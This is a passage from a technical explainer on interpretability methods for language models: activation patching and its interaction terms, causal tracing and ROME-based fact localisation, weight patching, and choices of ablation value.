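- direct effect = y(man, z from nurse) / y(nurse) − 1
- indirect effect = y(nurse, z from man) / y(nurse) − 1

The total effect in this example is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. Dividing by y(nurse) makes prompts with very different starting ratios easier to compare.

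Measuring the indirect effect takes three runs. The researcher runs the man prompt and stores z's activation, runs the nurse prompt to get the ordinary score, and then runs the nurse prompt again with the stored activation in place of z's own. Both nurse runs use the same input, so any change in the score must have come through z. To measure the direct effect, the researcher runs the man prompt with z held at its nurse value, so the change of prompt can affect the score only through other routes.

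The total effect measures more than bias. A model with no stereotype about nurses would score 1 on the nurse prompt but could score 13.1 on the man prompt, because "he" is the usual pronoun for a man. Its total effect would then be 12.1. A neuron with a large indirect effect in this experiment therefore carries information about the noun's gender, but it may not cause the model to associate nurses with women.

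The prompts for the attention heads avoid most of this problem. In "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the continuation "was caring" fits the nurse and "was screaming" fits the farmer. Vig and colleagues changed only "she" to "he" and measured the ratio of the two continuations' probabilities. The professions stay the same, so the ratio should change little in a model without stereotypes about either. For the intervention, they replaced a head's attention weights, which determine how much the head draws on each earlier word, with those from the other prompt.

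### Where the effect was concentrated

In GPT-2 Small, the average total effect on the profession prompts was 112.3. It was only 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the effect comes from training. On sentences like the nurse-and-farmer one, from the Winobias collection, the total effect was 0.249 in GPT-2 Small and 1.049 in the largest GPT-2. Both Winobias figures exclude sentences with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of the positive ones. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), a longer version of the study, also gives results without this filter. For GPT-2 Small, the filter keeps 87 of 160 sentences, and the total effect over all 160 is 0.115.

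A few attention heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest. Replacing the attention weights of 10 heads, chosen one at a time by how much each added to the effect, matched the effect of replacing those of all 144. The first six chosen were in layers 4 and 5. In one example sentence, one of the heads with the largest effects attended to the stereotypical candidate, another to the words after that candidate, and a third to the other candidate.

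The other 134 heads may also affect the prediction. Vig and colleagues observe that many heads reduce the indirect effect when added to the group. The effect of all 144 heads is therefore a net effect, in which some heads partly cancel others, so a group chosen for its large positive effects can easily match it.

Replacing the activations of 4% of neurons was enough to match the full effect, and 57% of those neurons were in the word embeddings (the values that first represent each word) or the first layer after them. The experiment's design partly explains this location. Vig and colleagues replaced activations at the profession's position, and replacing every embedding value there amounts to replacing the word itself, which must produce the full effect. The design did not similarly guarantee that so few neurons would be enough.

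Two other language models, Transformer-XL and XLNet, also had a few dominant heads. Results for BERT and related models, which fill in blanks instead of continuing a text, varied with how Vig and colleagues scored the continuations. All of these models date from 2018 or 2019.

### Effects that do not add up

The neurons' individual indirect effects in GPT-2 Small sum to 4.0, but replacing all the neurons together has an effect of 112.3. In the largest model, the figures are 2.9 and 225.2. Vig and colleagues conclude that the neurons amplify one another's effects.

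Much of this gap could come from using a ratio as the score, though. Suppose 100 neurons each multiply the ratio y by 1.0484, whatever the others do. Each has an effect of 0.0484 alone, so the individual effects sum to 4.84. Together they multiply the ratio by about 113, which is an effect of 112, even though they don't influence one another. On a logarithmic scale, their effects would add up exactly. The logarithm of the ratio of two pronouns' probabilities is their logit difference, so using the logit difference as the score instead can remove an apparent interaction.

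The attention heads behaved differently. Their individual effects summed to within 0.7% to 11.3% of their joint effect on Winobias. For single heads, the total effect was also roughly the direct effect plus the indirect effect, which nothing guarantees in a nonlinear network. Vig and colleagues prove that the sum is exact if a unit's effect is the same under both prompts:

y(he) − y(he, z from she) = y(she, z from he) − y(she)

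On the left, the researcher removes the unit's new value from the "he" run, and on the right, inserts the same value into the "she" run. When Vig and colleagues plotted the two sides against each other for all heads and sentences, the fitted line had a slope of 1.04 and an R² of 0.78. The two sides therefore agree well on average, but individual cases scatter around the line.

### The interaction term in activation patching

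Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, study what happens when the two sides of that equation differ. Let a be the clean prompt, which produces the behaviour of interest, a′ the corrupted one, and Y(a, M(a′)) the score when the network runs on a but unit M has its activation from a′. Then

- patching the clean value in: PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)
- patching the corrupted value in: NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))
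- interaction: INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the third, so the natural indirect effect (NIE) equals the pure indirect effect (PIE) plus INT. The total effect Y(a) − Y(a′) equals PIE + PDE + INT, where PDE, the pure direct effect, is Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′). Researchers usually rank units by NIE, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that this ranking mixes a unit's own effect with an effect that depends on the rest of the network.

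The three-unit network, y = 2·h1 + max(h2, h3), has the same problem. Suppose the clean input sets (h1, h2, h3) to (1, 1, 1), so y = 3, and the corrupted input sets them to (0, 0, 0), so y = 0. Removing h2 from the clean state doesn't change y, because h3 is still 1, but inserting h2 = 1 into the corrupted state raises y to 1. The last row of the table shows the results when the minimum of h2 and h3 replaces the maximum, so that both must be on to have an effect.

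| Unit | Clean value patched in (PIE) | Corrupted value patched in (NIE) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| h2, with max(h2, h3) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| h2, with min(h2, h3) | 0 | 1 | +1 |

Patching in corrupted values doesn't reveal h2's effect when either h2 or the other unit is enough on its own, and patching in clean values doesn't reveal it when both units are necessary. Only h1 has the same effect under both kinds of patching, because its contribution doesn't depend on the other units.

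Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the PIE "pure" because every route around the unit stays at its corrupted value. But this depends on which prompt counts as corrupted. If (1, 1, 1) were the corrupted state, the pure effect would be that of removing h2 from it, which is 0. Swapping the labels always turns one measure into the other with its sign reversed, while INT stays the same. In the gender-bias study, neither prompt is naturally the corrupted one, since "nurse" and "man" are both ordinary words. The natural indirect effect reported by Vig and colleagues is a PIE if the nurse prompt is treated as corrupted, but the same patched run gives an NIE if the nurse prompt is treated as clean. Both measures depend on context, because each is measured with the rest of the network in one particular state.

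### Why similar prompts hide interactions

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. Patching one head changes that head's contribution to the total, but the other contributions still come from the original prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use this structure to work out how large the interaction can be.

Let z′ be the residual stream in the corrupted run, δM the difference between the unit's clean and corrupted output, and δB the difference in everything that bypasses the unit. The four runs then apply the same downstream function Ψ at four points:

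INT = [Ψ(z′ + δM + δB) − Ψ(z′ + δB)] − [Ψ(z′ + δM) − Ψ(z′)]

The first bracket is the unit's effect when the rest is clean, and the second is its effect when the rest is corrupted. They differ only if the slope of Ψ along δM changes as one moves along δB, and a changing slope is curvature. Integrating the curvature over the parallelogram between the four points gives

INT = δMᵀ · H̄ · δB

|INT| ≤ ‖δM‖ · ‖δB‖ · (largest curvature in the parallelogram)

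where H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives. The upper limit on the interaction therefore grows with the distance between the clean and patched activations. The interaction itself can still be zero at a large distance, for instance if the curvature happens to cancel out.

A small example shows why distance matters. Suppose y = h2 + h3 + h2·h3. If both units go from 0 to 1, patching in h2's clean value has an effect of 1, and patching in its corrupted value has an effect of 2. The interaction accounts for half of the larger effect. If both units go only from 0 to 0.1, the effects are 0.1 and 0.11, and the interaction accounts for one eleventh of the larger effect.

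The interaction is zero when Ψ is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant) between the four points, or when either the unit or everything around it is unchanged between prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues expect the affine case in Tracr models, which are transformers compiled from written programs and used as test cases with known answers. They describe these models as piecewise affine, but that doesn't guarantee a zero interaction. The function max(h2, h3) is also piecewise affine, and its interaction is −1 because the four runs fall on different pieces. Still, interactions in Tracr models were very small, so a method that works on them may not have been tested on the kind of interactions found in trained models.

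To test the prediction about distance, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the activations of six GPT-2 Small heads from their clean values to their corrupted ones. The interaction grew roughly linearly with the distance, as the formula predicts when only δM changes and the curvature stays about the same.

They also ranked attention heads by PIE and by NIE on several tasks and compared the rankings, where 1 would mean identical order.

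| Task | What the corrupted prompt changes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | a singular word becomes plural | 0.989 |
| Indirect object | names trade places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | profession | 0.826 |
| Greater-than | starting year | 0.517 |
| Indirect object | new names, none repeated | 0.509 |

The tasks did not all use the same model, so not every difference in the table comes from the prompts. The two indirect-object rows are the best evidence because they use the same task and differ only in the corruption.

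Vig and colleagues found nearly additive effects for attention heads when they changed "she" to "he". Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain this result by the closeness of the profession prompts, but those prompts come from the neuron experiments. The explanation may still be right, since changing a pronoun is also a small edit, but the gender-bias row does not test it directly.

### Two rankings of the same heads

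The indirect-object task shows how much the choice of direction can change a ranking. The score is again the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues (2023) had already identified 26 attention heads involved in the task by removing heads both singly and in whole groups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head on 1,000 prompt pairs. The corrupted prompt in each pair used new names, with none repeated. Heads are numbered from zero, so L9H6 is head 6 in layer 9.

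| Head | Role | PIE (rank of 144) | NIE (rank of 144) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | copies the answer to the output | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | copies the answer to the output | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L5H5 | helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| L8H6 | steers later heads away from the repeated name | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
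| L10H7 | promotes the wrong name | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

L9H6 is the second most helpful head by one measure and the third most harmful by the other. The heads that copy the answer can raise the right name's score even in a corrupted run, so their PIE is large. L8H6 works through other heads, so inserting its clean output has no effect in a run where those heads are in a different state. Averages over 1,000 pairs also hide a lot of variation between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompts is larger than the absolute value of its average.

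### Why the obvious remedies fail

One response is to rank by PIE, which leaves out the interaction. In GPT-2 Small, this misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues count nine such heads, all in the top 26 by NIE, but only L5H5 is in the top 26 by PIE. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so the rest of the run can't use the information these heads supply.

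Keeping the NIE ranking has the opposite drawback. Wang and colleagues found four backup heads that behave much like the main answer-copying heads. These rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE.

Choosing more similar prompts makes the interaction small, so the two rankings nearly agree, but partly because both miss the same heads. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, both prompts still contain a repetition, and none of the four induction heads is in the top 26 by NIE. One of them, L5H5, ranks second when the corrupted prompt has no repetition. A high correlation between the two directions therefore does not mean that either one identifies all the units the task needs.

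Another option is to report each head's interaction alongside its effect. This shows that a head depends on other heads, but not which ones. For example, the repeated-name detectors and the two heads that promote the wrong name all have positive interactions, so a single number per head cannot distinguish the two groups. Removing L8H6 or one of its three companions makes the detectors less useful, because one of the heads that act on their signal is gone, but it makes the two wrong-name heads less harmful.

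The sign of the interaction can also mislead us about which units duplicate each other. All four backup heads have a negative interaction, as h2 does, which might mean that they duplicate the main answer-copying heads. If so, removing the main heads should increase the backup heads' effects, but three of those effects barely change. The effect of another backup head, L10H2, grows from 0.05 to 0.31, even though its interaction is only −0.07.

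Finding the partners requires patching units together. For any set of units, the joint effect of patching corrupted values in is the sum of the individual NIEs plus a term for every subset of two or more:

joint effect = Σ NIE(single units) + Σ xINT(subsets of two or more)

where xINT is the part of a subset's joint effect that its smaller subsets do not account for. In the three-unit network, removing h2 and h3 together lowers y by 1, although each alone lowers it by 0, so the whole effect is in the pair's term. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a milder version in the greater-than task, where GPT-2 Small completes a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17". They replaced the outputs of feedforward blocks, which process each position separately, with average values. Replacing the block in layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374, replacing the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517, and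 replacing both lowered it by 1.107. The pair's term is therefore 0.216, about a fifth of the joint effect.

The terms can also change the sign of a group's contribution. Patching corrupted values into all the heads outside the 26-head indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been patched. The outside heads therefore push the model towards the correct name while the circuit works, and towards the wrong name once it is patched.

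Measuring every term is impossible in practice. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets of two or more, and all 144 heads have about 2 × 10^43. Wang and colleagues needed far fewer because they had already grouped the heads by function. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest using single-head interactions to decide which groups to test. This shortens the search but may miss some partners.

### Choosing a direction

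Patching in corrupted values tests whether a unit is necessary, and patching in clean values tests whether it is sufficient. Patching in corrupted values has an advantage for explaining an actual prediction, because the rest of the network starts in the state that produced it. However, a low score may only mean that another unit compensates for the patched one. A low score from patching in clean values may only mean that the units the patched one works with are still corrupted.

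Running both directions takes little compute compared with searching through groups. For one pair of prompts and 144 heads, one direction takes 146 runs: two ordinary runs and one for each head. Both directions together take 290. If a head ranks high in both, its importance does not depend much on which of the two prompts the rest of the network processed. If a head's two scores differ, the difference is the interaction, which a single ranking would not show.

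Averaging the two directions gives the Shapley value in a game with only two players, the unit and the rest of the network. The average is 1/2 for h2. It is about 1.43 for L9H9 and 0.60 for L8H6, so neither head drops to the bottom of the list. If only one number can be reported, the average is a reasonable way to avoid overlooking a unit, but it no longer shows whether the unit can act alone or needs others.

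## Restoring internal states after corrupting the input: locating facts in GPT-2 XL

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) patched clean values into corrupted runs to look for where a language model recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, corrupts the prompt with random noise, so it doesn't need a second prompt with a different answer. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, it pointed to the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues concluded that the model stores facts there. Other researchers have since found similar patterns in many models but have also given good reasons to doubt that conclusion.

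### The Space Needle in three runs

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) applied causal tracing to the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. Causal tracing runs the model three times.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher stores the activations at every token and layer.
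2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the four tokens in "The Space Needle" and leaves the other five tokens alone. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the model starts from the noisy embeddings again, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one token and one layer with its stored clean value.

The score is the probability of the correct answer. A restored state's pure indirect effect (PIE) is the restored run's score minus the corrupted run's. Hase and colleagues divide the PIE by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs' scores, which makes facts with different starting probabilities comparable. For example, if the clean run gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 and restoring a state raised it from the corrupted run's 0.001 to 0.6, the result would be (0.6 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.65.

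Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of effects. A nine-token prompt in GPT-2 XL has 432 states to restore, so ten noise draws take 4,320 restored runs. With ten draws, the standard error is still about a third of the standard deviation between draws, so the map for a single prompt is much less precise than an average over many prompts.

### Average effects over 1,000 facts

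Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, using ten noise draws for each. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. Reducing it to one standard deviation hardly changed the prediction from the uncorrupted run, so restoring a state could have little effect. At full strength, the noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, a total effect they report as 18.6 percentage points.

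The researchers restored either the whole state at one layer or the contribution of the feedforward or attention block alone. Restoring a single block had almost no effect, so they restored ten adjacent blocks of the same type at a time.

| Restored activations | Token | Layer with the largest effect | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state at one layer | last of the subject | 15 | 8.7 |
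| Ten feedforward outputs | last of the subject | 17 (centre) | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | last of the subject | – | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | last of the prompt | 32 (centre) | about 8.0 |

The 8.7 figure is uncertain because an appendix to the same paper gives an average restored probability of 15.0% for that layer, only 6.5 points above the corrupted run.

Large effects at the last token of the prompt are expected, because the prediction comes from the final layer at that token. The new finding was the effect at the last token of the subject. A token in GPT-2 XL can only receive information from earlier tokens, so the last subject token is the first position where the subject's full name is available.

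Meng and colleagues then tested whether the restored states affect the prediction through the feedforward blocks. They restored a clean state at the last subject token but kept that token's feedforward outputs at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Keeping the attention outputs at their corrupted values produced no similar change. This suggests that the middle feedforward blocks turn the subject's identity into information that later layers can use to answer.

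The average map does not fit every fact. When Meng and colleagues picked the best layer separately for each fact, restoring the last subject token raised the average probability to 19.5%, compared with 15.0% when they used the single best layer for all facts. Some of that difference comes from picking the largest of 48 noisy estimates, but the best layer also varies between facts, as does the best token. In a prompt about who makes Windows Media Player, for example, the decisive token was "Windows", which already identifies Microsoft.

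### How the map depends on the noise, the score and the window

A researcher can also corrupt a prompt by swapping its subject for a similar one. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *PatchLens*, using their browser tool for activation patching. They copied the layer-20 state at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the model's prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". Decoding the copied state directly into words ranked "France" first and "Paris" third, so decoding a state can give a different impression from patching it.

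In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared corrupting the subject with noise to swapping it for another subject, using 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. They restored the feedforward outputs of five adjacent layers at a time at the last subject token. With noise, the effect of restoration peaked clearly around layer 16, but with swapped subjects the peak was much less visible. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

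One possible reason is that swapping "Eiffel Tower" for "Colosseum" leaves much of the information in place, including that the subject is a famous landmark in a European city. Restoring a state can only show the effect of what differs between the subjects. Noise also removes the information they share, so restoring a state can recover more.

Zhang and Nanda also suspect that noise puts the model into states it never encountered in training. Their evidence is from the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. On ordinary prompts, the heads that copy the answer give the correct name an average of 0.58 of their attention. With noise on the repeated name, they give the two names 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally direct this attention recovered the whole logit difference after a name swap, but only about half of it after noise. The noise had therefore disrupted more than the information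 about which name repeats. This is only indirect evidence about factual recall, and noise does not always exaggerate a peak. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping produced the sharper peak.

The choice of score affects which token looks most important. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided the sum by the effects at the middle subject tokens.

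| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

When the input is corrupted with noise and the effect is measured by logit difference, the middle tokens have a larger total effect than the last token. The last token's importance therefore depends heavily on using probability as the score, while the peak in the middle layers depends more on using noise.

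Measuring effects by probability can also miss harmful units, because probability cannot fall below zero. In the indirect-object task, swapping the names lowered the probability of the correct one to 0.03 on average, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most another 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean, which for a harmful head meant below −0.027. One of the two known wrong-name heads scored −0.022, so they missed it using probability, but they detected both heads using the logit difference.

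A wide window makes the peak larger but locates the effect less precisely. The window that Meng and colleagues centred on layer 17 covers layers 13 to 22, so it measures the effect of restoring all ten layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared restoring a window at once with restoring its layers one at a time and adding up the effects. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured the effect on probability, the peak from joint restoration was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak from the summed effects for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, respectively.

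One explanation is that restoring one layer has less effect unless the others are restored too, as with h2 and h3 when min(h2, h3) replaces max(h2, h3) in the three-unit network. Using probability as the score can also make layers appear to interact, as using the ratio did in the gender-bias study. Suppose there are two possible answers, the correct one starts 4 logits behind, and each of two layers adds 2 logits. Restoring one layer raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.018 to 0.119, while restoring both raises it to 0.5. The joint effect is 2.4 times the sum of the single effects. Using probability cannot fully explain Zhang and Nanda's result, because they typically found a gap of at least 20% across both scores.

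They recommend swapping tokens where possible, scoring with the logit difference, and trying single layers before windows.

### The same map in other models

Meng and colleagues found similar maps in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although attention in the first layers mattered more there than in GPT-2. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* They found the same early feedforward effects in GPT and LLaMA models, but in Qwen and DeepSeek models, early attention blocks had the larger effects. The DeepSeek model in their main comparison is a fine-tuned Qwen model, so the Qwen and DeepSeek results are not independent.

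Choe and colleagues also found that corrupting the early attention outputs in these models hardly weakened the effect of a restored state. They concluded that this test does not suppress attention enough, so they instead set the outputs of five adjacent layers to zero, which again pointed to early attention. But the restoration and corruption results need not conflict. Restoring an attention output tests whether it can help recover the prediction in a corrupted run, whereas corrupting it after restoring a state tests whether the effect of that state still depends on that output. The restored state may already contain what the attention block would have added.

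*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the comparison to models that fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. All four models studied had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the feedforward blocks, and a late site at the answer, mainly in attention. The early peak was weaker in the masked diffusion models, even on facts that the models predicted with similar confidence.

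### Editing as a test of location

Causal tracing changes activations, but Meng and colleagues wanted to know which weights hold a fact. They focused on the second weight matrix of a feedforward block, W, and treated it as a lookup table. A vector k representing the subject serves as the key, and the product W·k is the stored value. Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), finds a value v* that makes the model give a chosen false answer, then changes W so that the key retrieves it:

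W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W_new by k gives the intended value v*. The matrix C summarises the keys found in ordinary text, and including it keeps the change to other stored values small.

On 7,500 test records in GPT-2 XL, ROME made the false answer more probable than the true one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of rephrased prompts. Edits carried over to rephrased prompts best when made at the last subject token around layer 18, close to the site that causal tracing had found. Meng and colleagues took this match to confirm that the middle feedforward blocks store the facts.

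Hase and colleagues tested the match fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and edited each one separately at nine different layers. Their main measure of success was how far the edit raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

rewrite score = [p_after(false) − p_before(false)] / [1 − p_before(false)]

They compared this score with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer. If tracing had found where the model stores a fact, edits should have worked better at layers with a large effect. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers.

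They also fitted regressions to see what predicts the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because ROME averaged 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. The study's other experiments are more convincing. They covered four editing methods and five editing tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the task was to make the model give the true answer to a noisy prompt, which closely resembles causal tracing itself.

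The averages in Meng and colleagues' study can still be correct, because tracing effects and editing success can both peak in the middle layers on average even if facts with large tracing effects at a given layer are no easier to edit there than other facts. But tracing a particular fact would barely help an engineer choose which layer to edit.

Hase and colleagues explain this by noting that each transformer layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer may override what several others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." In the three-unit network, for example, zeroing h2 has no effect when all three units are 1, but multiplying h2 by 3 before taking the maximum raises y from 3 to 5. This edit works because h2 can affect the output, even though the original output didn't depend on it.

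Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing measures where activations carry information about a fact, not where an edit works best. They still credit it with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, question whether a successful edit is much evidence of location. They adapted methods for aligning language models to find the best edit at a given location. In one example, the evidence from editing looked strong, but edits at random locations could work as well as aligning the full model. If edits can succeed in many places, their success is a poor test of where the fact was originally. This weakens the support that ROME gave to Meng and colleagues' account, and it also limits how far Hase and colleagues' result counts against that account.

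### Where information takes effect and where the weights hold it

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) suggest that a fact has no single location. They look for sets of layers that are enough to recall a fact in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", and the answer is "German". They first find the earliest layer whose state at the name can replace all later states at that position without changing the answer. For this prompt, it is layer 9.

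They then skip as many of the earlier layers as possible. They feed the embedding of the name straight into a later layer and fill the skipped layers with activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. Jumping to layer 5 changes the prediction to "English", but jumping to layer 4 keeps it as "German". From layer 4, the search can jump to layer 8.

For most facts, the resulting set contained several layers with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one alternative set, which was longer and extended deeper into the model. Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit can succeed at any layer the computation needs, whether or not that layer's weights store the fact. This proposal fits the results of Hase and colleagues, but finding several sets for a fact does not by itself show which layers are easiest to edit.

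Another reply is that causal tracing finds where information takes effect, which may be far from the weights that produce it. Looped transformers illustrate this because they run the same layers, with the same weights, several times. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports that facts become readable later when a model has memorised more of them, and that the timing depends on how the model was trained. Since all passes share the same weights, a fact that becomes readable on a later pass cannot be stored in weights that only that pass uses.

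Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, test the weights directly. They start with two models of the same architecture, one of which has had extra training and shows some ability more strongly. They copy the weights of one head or neuron from the specialised model into the base model, run both on the same input, and measure how much of the difference between the models this removes:

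effect = [F(base with copied weights) − F(base)] / [F(specialised) − F(base)]

F measures how closely an activation in a chosen layer matches a direction associated with the ability. Activation patching between the same two models uses the same formula but copies a unit's activation instead of its weights.

Adding an earlier unit g to the three-unit network shows how the two can differ. Let h1 copy g, and let h2 and h3 stay at 1. Suppose the extra training changed only the weight from the input to g, so that g is 0 in the base model and 1 in the specialised one. The base model then outputs 1, and the specialised model outputs 3.

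| Copied into the base model | y |
|---|---|
| nothing | 1 |
| activation of h1 | 3 |
| weights of h1 | 1 |
| activation of g | 3 |
| weights of g | 3 |

Activation patching has the same effect at h1 and g because both carry the new information. Weight patching identifies only g, where the training made its change.

Sun and colleagues applied activation patching and weight patching to Llama-3.2-3B and its instruction-tuned version. For an instruction to write in capital letters, activation patching mostly identified attention heads in the middle layers, whereas weight patching mostly identified neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons supply the information and the middle heads gather it and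 pass it on.

They also traced which neurons supply the 20 top-ranked heads. On average, 51% of these neurons matched the ones found by weight patching on the capital-letters task, and 35% did across six tasks. Some of that overlap may arise because both methods use the same weight differences and the same measure of the ability.

The weight patching experiments study instruction following, so they do not show where GPT-2 XL stores the location of the Space Needle. Weight patching also finds only weights that differ between the two models, so it would miss anything the base model already contains, which may be much of what an ability needs. Applying it to factual recall would require a pair of models in which only one had learned the fact.

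## Choosing the replacement values: zero, average, resampled and optimal ablation

In the search for facts in GPT-2 XL, swapping the subject of a prompt gave a flatter map than adding noise to it. The choice of replacement also matters when researchers replace the activation of an internal unit, because the new value can give later layers false information as well as remove information. Researchers have tried many kinds of replacement on the indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 Small has to choose "Mary" over "John". For a typical unit on this task, setting the activation to zero gives an importance about nine times as large as using the least damaging constant.

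### What each replacement removes and adds

Suppose one attention head copies "Mary" to the output. Zero ablation removes the name, but it also removes any constant the head adds on every prompt, which later layers may need. If the head's output is never close to 0 on ordinary prompts, later layers also receive a summed input they never received in training.

Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over many prompts. This keeps the part of the output that is constant across prompts and removes only the part that varies. However, an average over many names may not resemble the output for any single name, so it too can be a value the head never produces.

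Resampling ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt, chosen at random. The replacement is a value the head does produce, and it is unrelated to the current prompt. But if the answer to the other prompt was "Susan", the head now promotes "Susan", a name that does not appear in the current prompt.

Counterfactual ablation is activation patching from a matched prompt, such as the same sentence with three new names. Because the two prompts are otherwise identical, the copied value conflicts less with the other units. However, the copied value also preserves any information the prompts share, and researchers have to design a suitable matched prompt for every task.

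Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information about the input "deletion" and the insertion of false information "spoofing". Spoofing can make the network treat the input as a different one. It can also give later layers contradictory information of a kind that never came up in training.

The three-unit network, y = 2·h1 + max(h2, h3), is small enough that we can separate the two effects. Suppose half of all inputs turn all three units on and the other half turn them all off, so y is either 3 or 0. The table shows the average squared change in y after replacing one unit's value.

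| Unit replaced | Zero | Mean | Resampled | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 (at 0.5) |
| h1, if it is 1 on every input | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 (at 1) |
| h2 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 (at 0) |
| h2, with min(h2, h3) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 (at 1) |

A constant h1 carries no information about the input, and only zero ablation gives it any importance. If h1 varies, resampling gives it twice the importance that mean ablation does, because the squared difference between two independent draws averages twice the variance.

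h2 always has the same value as h3, so losing its information costs nothing. Mean and resampling ablation still give it some importance, because they can make h2 positive while h3 is 0, which raises y. Zero happens to be harmless here, but if the minimum replaces the maximum, the harmless value is 1.

In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (2022), Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, prefer resampling. They argue that researchers who say a unit doesn't matter for a task usually mean that its activations carry no information relevant to the task. Later layers may still need those activations to look normal. Resampling keeps the unit's usual range of values and breaks only their connection with the current input.

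They object to constants partly because the result can depend on coincidence. Suppose a network that predicts a number gives larger answers when an irrelevant unit is set to its mean. Mean ablation then increases the errors on data where the network's predictions are usually too high, which makes the unit look useful, and reduces them where the predictions are usually too low, which makes it look harmful.

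Replacing a unit's value with a constant can also hide its role. Chan and colleagues imagine a network with three modules that normally uses the first two but was trained in a way that makes it switch to the third when the second is inactive. Setting the second module to its average, which is zero, triggers this switch, so performance hardly changes. Resampling keeps the second module active but with the wrong information, so performance falls. Both results are correct, because the network normally depends on the second module but can perform almost as well without it.

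### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson want to know how well the network could have done the task without the unit. They therefore look for the constant that changes its predictions least:

a* = argmin over a of E over x of [ L( M(x, unit set to a), M(x) ) ]

M(x) is the unmodified network's prediction on input x, and L measures how far the modified prediction is from it. For the indirect-object task, L is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The expected loss at a* is the unit's importance under optimal ablation.

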